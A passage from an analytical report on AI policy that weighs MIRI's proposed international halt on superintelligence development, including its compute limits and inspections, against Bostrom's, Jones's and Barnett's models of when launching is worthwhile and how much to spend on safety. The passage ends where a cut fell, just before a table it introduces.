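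The drafters would also restrict research, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power, and limiting computing power alone would leave algorithms free to improve. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips that once needed two years to match a run at the upper threshold could do it in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself brought a sevenfold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress. Eventually, home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

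### How inspectors would check

Checking the chips is the more practical part. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into declared facilities. The drafters think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them.

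Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Research is harder to police than computing power because ideas don't require factories or large amounts of electricity that inspectors could detect. The drafters would rely on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, and they are reassured that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is sympathetic to restraint but considers algorithms significantly harder to control than chips. As algorithms improve, any chips that inspectors have missed become more dangerous.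 This is probably the agreement's weakest point, because the limits on computing power won't remain effective for long if the limits on research fail.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to help with reasonable measures against outsiders or at least not obstruct those measures. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. An equally good record would not be enough here, even though most people count that treaty as a success, because a single superintelligence might kill everyone.

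### "Wouldn't a less costly plan work?"

The drafters consider several less demanding plans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the drafters think someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Supporters of a halt argue that it would be harder to enforce if governments waited until the danger was clearer. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. By then, more chips will have spread around the world, and some governments may have built secret facilities.

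Advocates of a halt accept that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk of extinction, but they are not confident it would be long enough. Governments that prepare for a long halt can always shorten it, whereas a short one may end before anyone has solved alignment.

Many AI companies favour a cheaper plan, which is to have AI do the alignment research. The drafters object that an AI capable of solving the problem may already be dangerous, while one weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve it. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious, but call it an "irresponsible gamble". They also doubt that society can rely on building defences as new dangers appear, because some weapons, such as engineered diseases, may stay much cheaper to use than to stop.

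Most of these answers depend on alignment being hard. If supervised AI systems could solve it within a year, a one-year pause would do nearly as much good as a halt of several decades, with far less lost to delay. The drafters reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so it is prudent to plan for the worse case. That is a good reason to keep a long halt available, but a weaker reason to commit to one now.

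The drafters do not expect governments to sign soon and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), even the world leaders who spoke up about the superintelligence race at the United Nations in September 2026 called for pacing and coordination.

### How much depends on near-certainty

People who care only about those now alive should support a halt, but only if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. Bostrom calculates that launching at once gives people a longer average remaining life than never launching, as long as the chance of extinction is below 97 percent. This assumes that success would give people another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. At a risk of 92 percent, which fits MIRI's "upward of 90%", launching would still give them an average of 112 years.

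A supporter of the halt can reply that the 1,400 years are speculative, or that a halt would only delay the launch until it is safer. The second reply is weaker than it seems, because if alignment takes several generations, most people now alive will die before the launch and benefit no more than if it had never happened.

Many people who worry about AI put the risk far below 90 percent. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Moderate doubts about each can together lower the estimate considerably. If someone thinks that alignment has a 60 percent chance of failing, that a misaligned system would succeed half the time, and that there is a one-in-three chance that nothing beforehand would make people change course,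 their estimate of the risk is 10 percent.

The drafters think a 10 percent risk is already far too high. They note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a powerful argument that governments are doing too little about AI. It does not show that governments should halt frontier development for decades, since nuclear regulators let plants operate, and people who go without nuclear power can get electricity from other sources.

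The figures used earlier in the report give a rough idea of how long a halt could last at these probabilities before it led to more deaths than it prevented. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all other causes in 13 years. So if a halt removed the whole risk, and if AI would otherwise have ended all ordinary deaths on arrival, the halt could last 13 years before reaching that point. At 5 percent, it could last six and a half. If AI prevented only half of ordinary deaths, those periods would double, to 26 and 13 years. A halt of several decades is hard to justify on this basis, so anyone who wants one at 5 or 10 percent needs a further premise, most commonly that future generations count too.

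The case for a halt could also rest on consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores whether people agree to the gamble, and argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, a 10 percent chance would justify a halt without any counting of deaths. But Haggstrom cites no survey to support this, and the objection also applies to a halt, since nobody has asked the terminally ill whether they agree to wait.

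A more modest proposal, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", is to make governments able to stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that they must. Without that ability, humanity would not survive a situation in which only restraint could save it. MIRI gives top priority to something similar, an "off switch" that would let governments shut frontier projects down. It hopes the idea will attract people who oppose a full ban, because an off switch would also help with smaller accidents. An off switch needs much of the same chip tracking as a halt, but it lets development continue until someone uses it. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, an off switch is far easier to defend than a halt of several decades.

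### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. They also apply to a halt, some more strongly.

Several objections to a halt involve development moving somewhere worse. Work might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might push it into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. A military faction that controlled the best AI might also attempt a coup. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Supporters of a halt reply that these all describe a halt that has failed. The draft agreement would not exempt militaries, and it would deny chips to countries that stay out and send inspectors to those that join. This is a fair reply,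 but it depends entirely on the halt being global and well enforced. Bostrom's objection still applies to a halt by a few cautious countries, and Carlsmith also worries that restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage.

A pause could also let unused capacity build up, which researchers call an overhang. If companies keep making chips and improving algorithms but cannot train stronger models, they may use everything at once when the pause ends. AI would then advance in a sudden leap, and society would have no experience with the systems in between. To prevent this, the draft agreement would ban research on algorithms and let the Executive Council cap chip production. However, the cap is optional, and the drafters want chip production to continue so that people can use existing models, so some build-up of hardware is likely. The coalition could still raise the training thresholds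 gradually at the end of the halt. Both the research ban and a gradual exit require worldwide enforcement until the end, because a country that left early could make the leap on its own.

Enforcing a halt brings its own danger. Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism. The drafters answer that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research, that data centres could stay in private hands, and that hardly any individual owns 16 H100s. They add that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That last point holds only if someone can control a superintelligence, so it should be more persuasive to people who doubt Yudkowsky and Soares than to those who agree with them.

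If the research ban succeeded, enforcement could leave ordinary people's computers alone. If algorithms instead kept improving at the present rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than a single chip within three years to keep the same level of assurance. Governments would then have to either monitor ordinary people's computers or abandon the halt.

Other items on the list are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. If campaigners' calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, their later warnings may carry less weight. Badly written rules could produce paperwork instead of safety, and a campaign could polarise opinion or provoke the industry into sidelining its own safety researchers. Bostrom also mentions recession and longer exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Supporters reply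 that a pause looks much less premature after the incidents of 2026 than it would have in 2023, and that a government that has stopped development once will be able to do so again more quickly. They also point out that the world economy grew for a long time without superintelligence. These replies don't depend on the halt being global, but they are guesses about how the public and the markets would react.

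Finally, a temporary halt could become permanent. Each time it was due to end, decision-makers would be tempted to extend it, especially since they are seldom so old or ill that they might die waiting for AI's medical benefits. Biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research once they had agreed on safety rules, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 led to a complete phase-out.

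Supporters of a halt answer that it should end when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. The drafters suggest several conditions, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and wide agreement that the methods work, but they leave the details open. Under their rules, either the United States or China could veto a higher training threshold, so either government could prolong the halt indefinitely. Carlsmith adds that an international body may find it hard to judge whether a new system is safe unless its members share commercial secrets.

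Strict global enforcement would help keep development from moving to other countries, but it would also make a halt more likely to become permanent. Development could not resume anywhere without permission, whereas under a weakly enforced halt it would eventually resume somewhere. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can easily accept a higher chance of permanence. This is much harder to accept for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, because a permanent halt would give up a 90 percent chance of success.

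Bostrom thinks a pause would have the fewest side effects if a single leading company used its head start to take extra precautions, because the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, and MIRI thinks alignment may take generations.

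## The case for moving fast, for the sake of people alive now

A halt lasting generations does little for most people now alive, and Bostrom argues in detail that their interests favor a faster course. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that without it everyone still dies, and that the old and the seriously ill will die soon.

Bostrom thinks launching superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. A heart patient who refuses surgery faces a small risk of dying every day, and those risks add up, whereas a person who plays Russian roulette was in no danger before picking up the gun. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon can also make sense, though not for too long.

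### Now or never

The 97 percent limit on the extinction risk comes from Bostrom's first model, which leaves out the option of waiting. In the model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. The model assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Someone who faced that risk indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average.

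If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of remaining life, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better as long as x is below 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 percent. Both limits are higher if success also makes life better.

| Average years left after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
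|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even 33 percent is far above the median estimate of 5 percent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. So if the only alternative is never launching, the case for launching doesn't depend on a cure for ageing.

Bostrom warns that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on this basis. The model shows only that, if its assumptions hold, launching raises average life expectancy when the risk is below that level. It leaves out people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, and the differences between those who would gain and those who would lose. Bostrom adds in the conclusion that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

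The 97 percent limit applies to the chance of extinction, not the chance of misalignment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still. By this measure, a future where people live long, comfortable lives but have no say in anything counts as a success, even though it would be an existential catastrophe.

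### When to launch

In practice, developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, that research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, and that a share m of people die each year from other causes. A short extra wait then has one benefit and one cost:

- The chance of surviving the launch rises by g × p a year.
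- A share m of people die before the launch. They miss a success that would have come with probability 1 − p, so the loss is m × (1 − p) a year.

Waiting is worthwhile while its benefit exceeds its cost. The two are equal when the risk, p, equals m/(m + g), so the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to that level.

Appendix A of Bostrom's paper gives a slightly more exact version, (m − m₁)/(m + g), in which m₁ is the much lower mortality after a successful launch. Subtracting m₁ accounts for the years people live while they wait. Those years are few compared with 1,400, so the exact threshold is only about 3 percent lower than the simple one (10.8 percent instead of 11.1, for example).

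Bostrom sets m at 2.5 percent, or one in 40, because people have 40 years left on average. The simple rule then gives these results:

| Rate at which the risk falls (g) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 56% | None | None |
| 8% a year | 24% | 9.3 years | None |
| 20% a year | 11% | 7.5 years | None |
| 200% a year | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

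The rates compound continuously, so one of them can exceed 100 percent. At a rate of 200 percent, the risk falls by about 86 percent over a year.

Very slow progress in safety research favours an early launch because waiting achieves so little. If research cuts the risk by 2 percent a year, a risk of 50 percent falls by only one percentage point in the first year. In the same year 2.5 percent of people die, and half of them would have lived through a launch, which is a loss of 1.25 points. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because hardly any risk is left to remove after about two years. The longest waits come at rates in between. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest is a little over nine years, when research cuts the risk by about 8 percent a year.

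Under this rule, people who put the starting risk at 10 percent should launch at once unless research reduces the risk at a rate of more than 22.5 percent a year. A supporter of a pause would have to argue either that research can meet this demanding standard or that the rule is wrong.

Bostrom's table measures progress by how much the risk falls each year. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. These figures match the formula in the appendix, but one other entry does not. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, while the formula gives about 31. Correcting the error makes no difference to people with moderate estimates of the risk, but it more than doubles the wait for someone as pessimistic as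 MIRI's researchers.

### Why 2.5 percent is too high for a short delay

A more important problem is that the model gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, while only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies in a year. Both figures can be right, because 2.5 percent reflects an average of 40 remaining years of life, and most people die near the end of that time. For a delay of a few years, though, the 0.8 percent figure is the relevant one, so the model overstates the harm of waiting by a factor of about three.

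Putting 0.8 percent into the simple rule changes several results. If risk falls at 20 percent a year, people should launch when it reaches about 4 percent instead of 11 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent, that lengthens the wait from seven and a half years to more than ten. With a starting risk of 10 percent, waiting makes sense if research reduces risk by more than about 7 percent a year, instead of 22.5 percent. The loss from each year of waiting rises as the people now alive grow older, so this correction matters most for short pauses and gives less support to a halt of several decades.

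### Impatience, caution and a better life

Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the limit in the now-or-never model from 97 percent to about 44 percent. In the timing model, discounting matters most when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

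A better life after success has the opposite effect. If life would be twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears and launching at once is best again. But with 3 percent discounting and risk falling at 20 percent a year, an immediate launch is never best above a risk of about 22 percent, however good the future might be, because a better future also gives people more reason to make sure they reach it.

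The best time to launch is later if people are averse to gambling with their lives. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. The model therefore values each extra year of life a little less than the one before, using a curve that fits studies of how people value length of life. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this adjustment lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 when the starting risk is 50 percent. When the starting risk is 20 percent, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about a year.

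The curve still describes someone who is not very cautious. Leaving discounting aside, a person with these preferences and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying now and living another 102 years. In both cases above, this person launches when there is still about a one-in-five chance that everyone will die. Many people would want a much lower risk, and the studies behind the curve included no questions about gambling with the whole of humanity.

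### Why a pause should come late

These calculations assume that safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks research will move fastest just after developers build a system that could be launched as superintelligence, but before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Progress eventually slows again as they run out of easy problems.

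In one version of this multiphase model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three and a half months after a capable system exists, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pauses are as follows:

| Risk when the capable system first exists | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
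| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

Each of these pauses ends at a point where the risk starts to fall more slowly. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half of the risk, but another year after that removes only a twentieth of what is left. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk launches when it has fallen to about 26 percent, because in the model the benefits lost by waiting longer would then outweigh the further reduction in risk.

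Bostrom also considers what happens if developers can speed up the earlier phase. In one example, a capable system would normally be five years away, and research in the meantime lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. Even with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan, which the paper sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system straight away and then pause for 1.3 years.

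The plan depends on the pause at the end. With these numbers, building the system early and then pausing lowers the risk from 50 percent to 26 percent. If competition prevents the pause, developers launch at the full 50 percent risk. Taking the normal five years and then launching without a pause would carry a risk of about 39 percent, which is lower than if they rushed and then failed to pause. The model therefore justifies speeding up only if there is good reason to expect that the pause will happen.

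In this example, safety research progresses fastest in the first three and a half months, when it removes about 30 percent of the risk. A company with a lead of a few months might be able to use it for this part of the research and still launch first.

Developers would not know the size of the risk in advance, so Bostrom also models a case in which they test the system repeatedly. The more dangerous a system is, the more likely it is to fail each test. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 percent to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises slightly. Testing doesn't help if the people in charge would launch even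 after a failed test.

If a treatment slowed ageing before anyone launched superintelligence, far fewer people would die during a pause. In Bostrom's example, a 90 percent drop in age-related decline would let people wait 50 years at about the same personal risk as waiting less than ten today. But capable AI might also make the world more dangerous before superintelligence is launched, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates at that stage would more likely be a rise, since new medicines need long trials, which he considers a further reason to keep the pause short.

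### Growth, health and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones looks at a different benefit, economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it to show how the trade-off works.

By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value a year of life more and extra consumption less. If AI brings growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent risk of extinction, it is worth running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, after which the risk to people's lives outweighs the benefit of consuming more.

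How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. If gamma is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, no matter how much a person consumes.

With a gamma of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start with either gamma.

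A second model treats extinction as a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and allows for AI also saving lives. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In the last column, AI cuts yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
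| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma (the coefficient of relative risk aversion) of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is not worth much risk of extinction, but a longer life is. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying, so a fall in one can make up for a rise in the other. Extra money can't make up for a higher risk of extinction when people already have plenty.

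The case for speed therefore depends mainly on medicine. Someone with a gamma of 2 who expects AI to bring great wealth but not longer lives should refuse a 5 percent risk of extinction. If AI halves mortality, the same person should accept nearly six times that risk. Whether AI would extend life that much, and how soon, matters more than how much richer it would make people.

In the model, giving more weight to later generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings no medical gains, as one would expect. Surprisingly, if AI halves mortality, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk to about 91 percent. This is because the model adds up everyone's well-being, and longer lives mean that more people are alive at any one time. People who don't think a larger population is better in itself have no reason to accept that conclusion.

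Jones cautions that none of these results is a prediction or a recommendation (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024). They also leave out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds that option and assumes ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when AI is switched off. This growth weakens the case for taking risks with AI, because people can get richer without it. Where the effect is largest, the time for which AI is worth running falls from 37 years to 15.

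Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, reducing future welfare by around 0.4 percent. The pause helps if extra consumption keeps enough of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case it raises future welfare by more than 3 percent. So a short pause that lowers the risk at all might do a lot of good and would probably not do much harm.

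### Barnett's test

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, applies the same reasoning without a formal model. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one percentage point.

The arithmetic supports both of Barnett's judgements if AI would otherwise prevent all ordinary deaths. About 68 million people a year are likely to die over the next decade, so a ten-year delay would mean 680 million deaths, or about 8 percent of everyone alive. (Barnett's own figure is nearly a billion.) Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so if the delay achieved only that, more than eight people would die for each one saved. Even a two-year delay would lead to more deaths than a one-point cut would prevent.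 Barnett accepts a one-year delay that cuts the risk by ten points, which would lead to 68 million deaths but save 800 million lives on average.

Delay breaks even if each year of it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.85 percentage points. Many people who fear AI could easily expect a larger cut. Someone who thinks that ten years of careful work would lower the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent expects a cut of two points a year and should support the delay, even if only people now alive matter. Barnett opposes delay because of different factual beliefs, namely that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that pausing would hardly change the risk.

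Barnett also argues that the danger and the benefits come from the same abilities. An AI that could design microscopic machines to kill everyone could also design machines to cure ageing. This is a good reason not to assume in the same calculation that AI could be very dangerous but only slightly beneficial. It doesn't show that the danger and the benefits are equally likely or would arrive together. The benefits could come later, because medicines need trials, factories and doctors, while a hostile AI could act without approval.

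Where the evidence is unclear, Barnett favours a "presumption of liberty". Society-wide caution requires governments to restrict what people may do, and Barnett thinks those who want the restrictions should bear the burden of proof. This reverses the Wingspread rule. Innovation has lifted billions out of poverty, and Barnett doubts that humanity would be better off if Britain had industrialised slowly and cautiously.

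The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because people can examine only the technologies that humanity survived, whether or not the risks were wise to take. A presumption of liberty is also usually strongest for actions that endanger only the people who choose them, and a company that builds superintelligence puts everyone else at risk as well.

Barnett's account of how technologies become safe even partly supports a slower pace. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. This argues against a halt, since people can't learn from a technology they can't use. But noticing and fixing problems takes time, and the process stops working if new systems arrive faster than people can learn from the old ones.

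### One gamble or many

Critics object that a rule of this kind would probably lead to extinction if people kept following it. Suppose society slows down only when a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. It is then willing to accept a 1 percent chance of extinction to avoid a year's delay. If it accepted that risk every year for a century, the chance of extinction over that period would be about 63 percent.

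Defenders of the rule reply that society would not have to accept such a risk every year, because the purpose of taking it is to end ageing and disease. Once that has been achieved, another year's delay would lead to very few deaths. In Bostrom's model, mortality after a successful launch is 0.07 percent a year. If people then accepted no more than that much extra risk each year, their total extra risk over the following century would be about 7 percent.

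The reply works if one launch brings most of the benefits. But if AI improves in many steps, and each new system brings slightly better medicine and a small chance of disaster, mortality stays high and the same trade-off recurs with every system. The LEAP panel's forecast that life expectancy would rise by ten years even with rapid progress suggests that this could happen. Regulators would then have to decide whether to judge each release or the whole series, a problem Vredenburgh raised.

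Another critic, in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, argues that if earlier generations had followed this reasoning, they would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

The now-or-never model can justify a large risk of extinction for a small chance of much longer lives. Suppose a gamble gives survivors a 1 percent chance of 1,400 more years of life and otherwise leaves them with their usual 40. Survivors then get about 54 years on average, so the gamble is worth a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would agree to that. With discounting at 3 percent a year, the same gamble is worth a risk of less than 1 percent, which is much easier to accept. The most extreme results therefore depend on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as the next one.

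### Haggstrom's criticism

Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Haggstrom is dismayed that the new paper leaves those people out and defers the impersonal analysis to later work that may never appear. Readers may take away the message that AI should go faster, while Bostrom can always reply that the paper only explores one point of view. Haggstrom considers this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

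Haggstrom is especially alarmed that immediate launch can be the best choice in the paper even at a 95 percent risk. That result holds only without discounting, and only if safety research achieves nothing. If research lowers the risk by even 0.1 percent a year, the best choice is to wait about 17 years. The moderate cases are more troubling than the extreme one, because they rest on ordinary assumptions and still end with a launch at a risk of 20 percent or more.

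In the online discussion, Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that ethics may be so complicated that philosophers have to examine one part at a time. He adds that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of the claims in it that are not stated as conditional on the person-affecting view, such as the claim that surgery is the right analogy for developing superintelligence.

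Haggstrom also objects that the model counts how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what they want. Bostrom considers concern for others and expects it roughly to cancel out, because grandparents would wait longer for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. But this covers only concern for people who are already alive, and many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Haggstrom thinks it is paternalistic to reply that they are confused and would really prefer the extra years, when acting on that reply means a high chance of killing everyone.

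This objection is compatible with the person-affecting view, because existing people want humanity to survive and extinction would frustrate that wish. Someone who would give up a few years of their own life to make humanity's survival more likely has a reason to launch later than the model implies, even if we ignore the interests of people not yet born.

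## The case for heavy spending on safety without a long delay

Bostrom and the supporters of a halt disagree about how long people should wait for superintelligence, but both treat waiting as the main sacrifice that safety requires. People can also spend money to make AI safer. With moderate spending, development continues, so nobody has to wait much longer for the medicine that AI might bring. It is hard to know how much to spend, and economists approach that question by putting a price on the risk of death.

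### Ten million dollars a life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. It is based on what each person would pay to avoid a small risk of dying, not certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

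Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways of finding the figure. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can look at how much people spend on safety products such as bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

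Jones values avoiding one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. But people could spread the payment over several years. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones estimates that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

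Extrapolating from a 1-in-10,000 risk to a 1-in-100 risk is questionable. Someone who would give up $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one, and losing the last $1,000 would hurt much more than losing the first. Jones's full model accounts for this by making each further cut in consumption more painful.

Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people cut back on economic activity in response. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari doubts the parallel because Covid was clearly killing individual people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and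 it is less clear what the money would buy.

### Jones's formula

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it. At that point, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals three numbers multiplied together:

effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life

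Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01, in which case 10 percent more spending would lower a risk of 1 percent to 0.999 percent. The value of remaining life is in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Jones's lower bound is therefore:

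0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

That is about $1,000 per person. Lashkari reproduces the step and puts two question marks over the 0.01, which is fair because Jones supports that number only by calling it plausible.

In the full model, Jones replaces the 0.01 with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline case, half of the 1 percent risk would remain however much people spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total risk to 0.75 percent. Jones concludes that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at half a percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

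Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk (between 0 and 2 percent), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time until the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

These figures all exclude the value of future generations. Jones also considers people who care modestly about them, counting one future generation the size of today's population. In the baseline case, that raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

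Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar returns less than a dollar. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 years of GDP). If the product is below one, people should spend nothing. The product is 3 in the baseline case, but it would fall below one if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if the spending were one-fifth as effective.

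### A missing factor of ten

If a life is worth $10 million, the baseline answer of spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years cannot be right. It would cost about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000 a person, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person. Even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

The mistake is visible in the test for zero spending, where Jones multiplies by ten because ten years of spending do more good than one. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel out. Without the factor of ten, the product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The same factor appears in Jones's slides from August 2025. Gilson (2026) reports results from an interview with Jones that match the uncorrected ones, with an average of about 8 percent and zero in about a third of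 the runs.

With a ten-year horizon, Jones's answer for a given risk is the right one for a risk ten times as large. The table keeps all the other baseline assumptions and counts the full cost of ten years' spending.

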